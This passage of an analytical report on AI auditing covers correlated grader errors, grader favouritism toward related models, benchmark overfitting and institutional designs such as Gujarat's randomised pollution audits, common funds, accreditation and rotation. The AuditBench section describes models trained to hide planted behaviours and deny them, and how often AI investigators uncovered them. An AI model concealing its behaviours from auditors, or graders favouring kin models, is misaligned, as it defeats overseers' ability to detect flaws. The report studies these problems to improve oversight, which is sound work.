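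On 198 graduate-level science questions, the four-model panel was unanimously wrong six times, and *LLMs as a Jury* counts four of these as real shared errors. In one, all four models calculated an energy correctly but assumed, without saying so, that it should be given per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. Auditors make many such assumptions too, for example about whether an agent that withholds a fact has lied.

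The format of a test also affects how many errors models share. When Chen gave models multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. Audits mostly ask open questions, so they may be closer to the second case. Changing the kind of grader doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialised decision models, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors.

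### Graders that favour their relatives

A grader can also share errors with the model it is grading, in which case it will mark wrong answers as right. Kim and colleagues found that graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own company.

Goel and colleagues had nine graders mark 39 models' answers without an answer key. The graders tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers as 71% correct and a larger Llama model's as 67% correct, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Adjusting for accuracy weakened the link, but it remained significant for every grader.

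Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested favouritism more directly. Four families of open models chose between pairs of answers in 9,312 trials, and no model judged its own answers. Each family's grader favoured answers from other models in its own family, supporting them by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other graders did. Swapping the order of the two answers had a larger effect, reversing the verdict in 55% of pairs.

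*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test that uses frontier models as graders, shows no strong pattern of graders going easier on models from their own family. This bias probably depends on the task and how clear the grading instructions are, so an auditor should still check for it before letting a Claude model grade Claude. A bias of a few points would rarely hide a blatant flaw, but it could determine which of two similar products passes a certification threshold.

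### Training towards a common test

When auditors share a test, developers also have a single target to optimize for. Even without cheating, a developer that runs a public test after every change and keeps the changes that raise the score will gradually adapt its model to the test.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how much higher a model scores on a public test than on a closely matched private one. It describes an earlier study of 20 models in which some scored up to 16 points higher on the public test. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) found that a hidden test could reverse the public ranking in a contest for AI agents. One entry scored 45 on the public tasks and 64 on the hidden ones, which would have put it ahead of several entries that had beaten it by 18 points in public.

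*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' performance on benchmarks that leading developers report with their performance on other benchmarks. It found no statistically significant sign that developers had optimised for the reported ones, but this is a crude test because developers can also train for benchmarks they don't report.

Even when developers use a shared test honestly, it becomes less useful to auditors. Suppose a model has 100 flaws and a public suite can find 80 of them. The developer runs the suite, fixes all 80, and then invites an outside auditor. If the auditor runs the same suite, it finds nothing, because the suite can't detect the 20 remaining flaws. An auditor with an independent method that also catches 80% of flaws would find about 16 of them. This is a realistic concern for Petri. Anthropic already uses it on its own models, so an outside auditor who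 ran Petri's standard instructions on Claude would mostly be repeating the company's work.

Private tests help, but they can mislead in other ways. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated six developers that invest in response to benchmark scores. Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three, where the hidden test gave more weight to abilities in which developers had already invested heavily. Because this was a simulation, it shows only that private tests could have this effect.

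### The case for common tools

Without common tools, people can't easily compare results. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) found that a "safety score" can measure whether a model avoids leaking information, how well it adapts to a particular user's risks, or how safe its medical advice is. An insurer that receives these three scores for three different products can't tell which is safest. Brundage and colleagues add that without shared assessment, an industry-wide risk may be hard to detect until something fails. Auditors who all use different tools could therefore miss a common flaw as easily as auditors who share one bad tool.

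Shared tools also let people find a mistake once and fix it for everybody. Chen's first scoring program misread long-winded answers, which shifted one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Chen had saved the answers, so one correction fixed every model's scores without rerunning the models. If ten auditors had each written a private scoring program, they would have had to find ten sets of bugs. Free tools also make it much cheaper for small auditors to enter the market, and newcomers may bring ideas that the established firms lack.

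These advantages come mostly from sharing the harness, the record format and the definitions of scores. Auditors can share those and still write different tasks, use different graders and hire people with different backgrounds. A shared harness could still give every auditor the same error, as in the 30-minute example, but many users can inspect open code. A blind spot in a set of tasks is harder to notice because nothing visibly goes wrong.

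### How much variety is worth paying for

In the example of Ash and Birch, there was a 20% chance of a serious flaw that would cost everyone $50 million in total if nobody detected it. Suppose a first auditor would miss the flaw 20% of the time. Adding an independent second auditor with the same miss rate cuts that to 4%, which is worth 20% × 16% × $50 million = $1.6 million, more than the $1.25 million that Birch's audit cost. If the second auditor instead repeats the first one's result half the time and is independent otherwise, the miss rate falls only to 12%, which is worth $800,000. The second audit is therefore worth buying only if it is different enough from the first.

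A third independent auditor would be worth $320,000, or $32 million if the possible loss were $5 billion. Variety is therefore worth much more in audits of frontier models than in tests of scheduling agents. Extra grader models are far cheaper than extra auditors, but they also have diminishing returns. In Kohli's panel, five graders provided 90% as many independent votes as nine.

Variety isn't worth having if it means using much worse tools. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a more general version of the formula in the mortgage example, for two checkers whose miss rates, p₁ and p₂, can differ. With ρ again as the correlation, the probability that both miss a flaw is:

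p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Researchers tested 15 open models by reading their internal activations to see whether they treated false claims as true. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activations. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of flaws. Replacing one with a less similar checker that lowers the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would not reduce the share of flaws both miss if the new checker missed 26%.

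### Measuring variety

Using graders from different companies does not ensure that their errors are independent. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from two companies. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used a different set of 62 tasks, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12, while most of the other models were strongly correlated with one another. An auditor therefore has to measure independence on the kind of task it performs.

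*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure of how differently two models seem to produce their answers. Across ten benchmarks, models that differed more on this measure failed together less often. A simpler measure of difference in meaning did not predict joint failure once the researchers adjusted for ability and the first measure. Chen warns against relying on average correlations between pairs of models. Two panels can have identical pairwise correlations and still differ in how often all their members fail together, so it is safer to count those joint failures directly.

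Counting shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this by giving two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72." If both models label both claims as true, they share an error, whichever claim is false. This gives a minimum count, because it misses cases where both models label only the false claim as true.

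Planted flaws provide a more direct test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI investigator using ordinary conversation identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With access to Petri's results, it identified slightly fewer, 30.9%, but it was better at finding different things:

| Hidden behaviour | Found with ordinary conversation | Found with Petri's results added |
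| --- | --- | --- |
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Someone who used only the method with the higher overall score would drop Petri and usually miss the deference. If the two methods' misses were independent, using both would find the deference about 74% of the time and the animal-welfare behaviour about 97%.

Sheshadri and colleagues have released their tools and their models with planted flaws, so several auditors could examine the same models and count the flaws they all missed. The count would understate how often auditors all miss a real flaw if real flaws are unlike the planted ones, because researchers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have already thought of.

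## Ways to organise and pay for AI auditing

Developers can influence auditors largely because they choose them, pay them or control what the auditors see. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies can no longer choose or pay the auditors who check their factories' pollution. Although it did not involve AI, it is the best evidence available for any of the main proposals.

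### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its heavily polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Under the original rules, each plant chose and paid its auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), probably less than a full set of measurements cost, so auditors were probably skipping some.

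Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly moved 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use it.
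- **Central payment:** a common pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- **Bonuses:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

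Under the old system, auditors reported that pollution was within the legal limit about 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points, so false reports fell by roughly 80%. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain this drop, because audit firms that worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28% cut. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. More truthful AI audits might change developers' behaviour much less, since developers have rarely documented a response to serious findings and seldom face a penalty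 for ignoring them.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They tested the four parts as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Auditors reported higher pollution as soon as the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change. The parts also seem to depend on one another. A plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report if there were no back-checks, and an auditor could still win clients by being lenient if plants chose their own auditors.

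Gujarat then adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the regulator had not introduced on-site back-checks by 2019. We can't tell from the experiment whether this weaker version works.

Back-checks would suit routine AI tests because another auditor can rerun them. Repeating 20% of 2,000 tests of business agents, at the $1,500 per test used earlier, would cost $600,000, or $300 for each original test. Back-checks would also make it harder to operate like BF Borgers, the accounting firm that copied old working papers. A 20% check would have covered about 74 of its 369 clients. However, PCAOB inspectors had criticised the firm's work before the SEC closed it, so back-checks help only if someone acts on the results quickly.

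The package is harder to apply to frontier developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year, and a plant that refused an audit risked losing its water and electricity. A frontier developer has far fewer suitable auditors and can usually refuse them access. But a lottery could help with as few as four auditors. A developer that knows which one of the four is lenient can choose that auditor every time, while a lottery would pick it only a quarter of the time.

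### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. It estimates that each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the auditors and pay them.

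The fund would address the problem of developers capturing auditors by paying them, and it could also make the market less concentrated. If each of the six signatories of the White House accord paid $10 million a year, the fund would have $60 million a year, enough for 48 audits like Birch's. With a fixed cost of $1 million per auditor, the earlier formula gives a market of about seven firms, compared with two when developers spend $6 million. But if the leading auditors spent the extra money trying to outdo one another, there might be only four firms.

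A voluntary fund would still depend on the developers, because any of them could stop paying after a harsh report. A compulsory levy would be safer. The United States already uses one to pay for the PCAOB, the body that inspects financial auditors. CFO Dive reports that the 2026 levy on public companies and broker-dealers was set at $306 million.

Even a compulsory levy would not give auditors access to a developer's systems. METR takes no fees from Anthropic but still needs the company's permission. A single fund could also reduce the variety of evaluation methods in use. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to approve a set of methods that can change over time, but auditors might still all choose whichever one the fund seemed to prefer. The fund could avoid this by paying for audits that use different methods.

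Insurers, regulators or business customers could also pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any model yet because there is so little evidence. A buyer other than the audited company may also benefit from a flattering result, as insurers can from the private credit ratings they buy.

### Accreditation and an "auditor of auditors"

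Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This addresses the forecast's third premise, that buyers rely on reputation because they can't judge an audit themselves. An insurer that trusted the accreditation would have less reason to insist on a famous auditor, which would help competent newcomers.

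Accreditation does little without inspection. Gujarat's auditors already needed relevant degrees and had to requalify every two years. The regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports, but auditors still filed many. Inspectors could have caught them by reading the auditors' working papers, which buyers never see.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have ended the PCAOB's funding and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian found that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, according to *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* (Journal of Accountancy). The SEC later cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, and its chair's pay by 52%. The PCAOB has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs SEC approval, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget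 for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

The SEC also appointed a new PCAOB chair, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired auditor from EY, which the PCAOB inspects (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). In a *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*, a board member promises that inspections will focus more on firms' quality control systems. Yet the PCAOB has proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was also planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

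Some of these changes may be sensible savings, and the PCAOB's budget is still about 35 times that of the US government's AI testing centre. But the changes show that politicians can weaken a body that oversees auditors without abolishing it, and a new body overseeing AI auditors would have less money and fewer defenders.

### Repeating an audit

In re-performance, a second auditor repeats some of the first one's work, as in the Gujarat back-checks. This makes a false report more likely to be discovered. In the earlier example, an auditor with six equal clients had a financial reason to stay honest only if the chance of exposure was above about 17%. Repeating a random 20% of audits would be just enough, provided the second auditor never missed a false report.

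This works best when the question has a definite answer. A second auditor can check whether an agent really leaked data in 3% of conversations. A judgement such as METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is harder to check. If a second auditor used another reasonable method and got a lower figure, that wouldn't show that METR had done anything wrong. In Gujarat, the researchers could average over hundreds of readings to detect a bias, but there will be only a few deep audits of frontier developers each year.

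Re-performance also does little about monoculture if both auditors use the same tools. Gujarat's back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, which was a good way to catch invented readings but couldn't have caught a fault in the equipment. Similarly, rerunning Petri would expose an auditor who had made up its Petri scores, but it wouldn't reveal a flaw in the model that Petri can't detect.

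### Joint audits

In a joint audit, two firms examine the same company and share responsibility for the opinion. For decades, France has required this of companies that publish consolidated accounts. The rule has helped Forvis Mazars, a firm outside the Big Four, to audit many of the country's largest companies. But research comparing French companies with those in countries that require only one auditor, including Britain, has tended to find higher fees in France and no clear gain in quality.

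Britain's Competition and Markets Authority recommended in 2019 that most FTSE 350 companies have two auditors, at least one from outside the Big Four. The government preferred shared audits, in which a smaller firm would audit some of a group's subsidiaries. It then shelved its reforms, so Britain has no results from a compulsory scheme.

One reason joint audits may disappoint is that the firms divide the work. Suppose each auditor misses 20% of flaws and their errors are independent. If both examine everything, they miss only 4%. If both examine 30% of the company and split the rest, they miss:

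0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.2%

A joint audit of a frontier developer could be a good way for newcomers to gain experience. For example, an accounting firm could examine the developer's records while METR tested the developer's monitoring. But they would do little to check each other's work unless both also examined some of the same evidence.

### Rotation

Requiring a developer to change auditors every few years mainly helps prevent friendships between the auditor and the developer's staff. It also reduces the developer's power to threaten the auditor, because an auditor in its final year will soon lose the client anyway. The next auditor may also use different methods and find something the previous one missed.

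Rotating audit firms does not by itself make audits reliable. Under Gujarat's old system, an audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, and the reports were still unreliable. Rotation also does not necessarily help smaller auditors. Large British listed companies must change audit firms at least every 20 years, but the FTSE 350 companies that changed in 2024 all moved from one Big Four firm to another. American law requires lead partners to rotate but not firms, although three former SEC chairmen argued for rotating firms when Congress was preparing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

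The main cost of rotating auditors is that each new one has to learn how the company works. If learning adds $500,000 to an auditor's first audit of a developer, changing every two years costs an extra $250,000 a year, while changing every five costs $100,000. Because so few people can audit a frontier developer, rotating individuals within a larger firm may be more realistic than rotating firms, but METR may be too small even for that.

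### Public bodies for the most sensitive tests

Stein and colleagues suggest dividing the work between governments and private auditors. Public bodies would be directly involved in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need grey- or white-box access. Private auditors would do most black-box tests, as well as audits of security and company procedures, under public supervision.

In aviation, one of the nine auditing systems the study compared, public bodies help to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and public bodies only check the auditors. The study didn't measure which systems work best.

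Public bodies that test AI systems don't depend on developers' fees, and with a legal right of access they wouldn't need developers' permission. Public testing would also keep the most dangerous information among fewer people. But it exposes the tests to political pressure and requires a large, expert staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, a staff of 200 would cost $50 million a year, five times the current budget of the US testing centre.

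A public body without enough experts may come to rely on the companies it is supposed to check. Brundage and colleagues describe how America's aviation regulator delegated more and more work to Boeing, until Boeing itself was certifying 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX, an aircraft whose two crashes killed 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39% perceived undue pressure from management.

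### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market for regulation. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. For example, the government might require that customer-service agents almost never reveal one customer's data to another, and leave each regulator to decide how to test for this.

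Competition would give regulators a reason to find cheaper and better methods, and different methods would reduce monoculture. But companies could choose the most lenient regulator, as bond issuers can with rating agencies. The government is supposed to prevent this by withdrawing the licences of regulators that fail to achieve the required outcomes. That could work for customer-service agents, because the government could test many of them, but it would work much less well for catastrophic risks, because a careless regulator might go years without a visible failure.

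American bills use a related idea, the independent verification organisation (IVO), an expert body that a government approves to assess AI systems. The bills differ a good deal:

- **California** has the most advanced law. SB 813 directs the state to set up a system for qualifying and designating IVOs, as ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* explains. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026, along with a law creating a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California is due to certify verifiers by 2028, as Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.
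- **Virginia** has only ordered a study of whether to develop an IVO system, which Fathom (2026) announced in April.
- **Connecticut's** legislature passed a voluntary pilot, Fathom reports.
- **Congress** has a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal testing centre would license IVOs to oversee frontier models. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, an IVO would notify the US Attorney General if a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat.

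Fathom promotes the IVO model and sponsored California's bill, so it is not a neutral judge of the model. None of these systems has produced results yet. California may also go further with the Assure Act, a bill reported on 7 December that would put outside safety auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

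### Where the remedies conflict

**Accreditation can keep out new auditors.** Suppose developers spend $16 million a year on deep audits and each auditor has a fixed cost of $1 million. The earlier formula gives four firms. If strict accreditation adds $3 million a year to each auditor's fixed cost, for secure facilities, staff and paperwork, the formula gives only two. The remaining auditors may be better, but developers will have fewer alternatives, and the government will find it harder to close a bad one.

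The problem is worse when the law requires audits before the profession is ready to do them. Illinois enacted an AI safety law in 2026 that requires audits of developers, but CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) says the profession the law describes doesn't exist. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation with endorsements for particular specialisms. A small biology evaluator could then qualify to run biology tests without meeting the requirements for examining a whole company.

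**Liability favours large auditors.** An auditor that has to pay damages for a bad report has a strong reason to be careful. But if the law required every auditor to carry insurance costing $1 million a year, this would add $20,000 to the cost of each audit for a firm that does 50 a year, and $500,000 for one that does two. Safe harbours, which protect auditors from liability if they follow an approved procedure, would make insurance cheaper but could encourage auditors to check only what the procedure requires.

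**Assignment weakens the reward for a good reputation.** *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that Gujarat's better auditors seemed to earn more under the old system, though the estimates were imprecise. Their clients also received fewer costly penalties. If a lottery assigns the work at a flat fee, an excellent auditor gets no more work and no higher fee than a mediocre one.

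The bonuses in the experiment partly solved this by paying the most accurate auditors 50% more than the least accurate. An AI fund could also give auditors with good back-check results more chances in the lottery. But if the same few auditors kept getting the best results, they would gradually get most of the work. A fund could cap each auditor's share, but it would then sometimes have to assign a less accurate auditor.

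Bonuses also need an accurate measure of audit quality. A fund could rerun tests of scheduling agents, but it would struggle to score an auditor's judgement about whether a frontier developer's safeguards are adequate. Assignment with bonuses is therefore easiest to justify in the cheap tier. For frontier audits, a fund would probably need more expert reviews of auditors' work, which would bring back some of the reliance on reputation.

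| Design | Low quality in the cheap tier | Concentration | Capture | Monoculture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment, central payment, back-checks and bonuses | Strong help, with the best evidence | Helps if small auditors get assignments | Helps against payment and dismissal, less against friendships | Little help if checkers use the same tools |
| Common fund | Little help unless it also checks the work | Helps if it pays for newcomers | Helps against payment, but not control of access | Depends on whether it pays for different methods |
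| Accreditation and inspection | Helps if inspectors act quickly | Strict rules make it worse; trusted accreditation helps newcomers | Some help, but politicians can weaken the inspector | Can make it worse by standardising methods |
| Re-performance | Strong help at low cost | Little effect | Helps by exposing false reports | Helps only if the second auditor uses different methods |
| Joint audits | Usually too expensive | Helps if one auditor must be a smaller firm | Some help if both examine the same evidence | Helps if their work overlaps and their methods differ |
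| Rotation | Little help alone | Little effect | Helps against friendships and threats of dismissal | Some help if the next auditor uses different methods |
| Public bodies for sensitive tests | Little direct effect | Concentrates sensitive tests in one body | Helps against dependence on fees, but adds political pressure | Helps if private auditors also test the same risks |
| Licensed private regulators | Helps if the government can measure results | Could help if licences are affordable | Companies may choose the most lenient | Could help by encouraging different methods |
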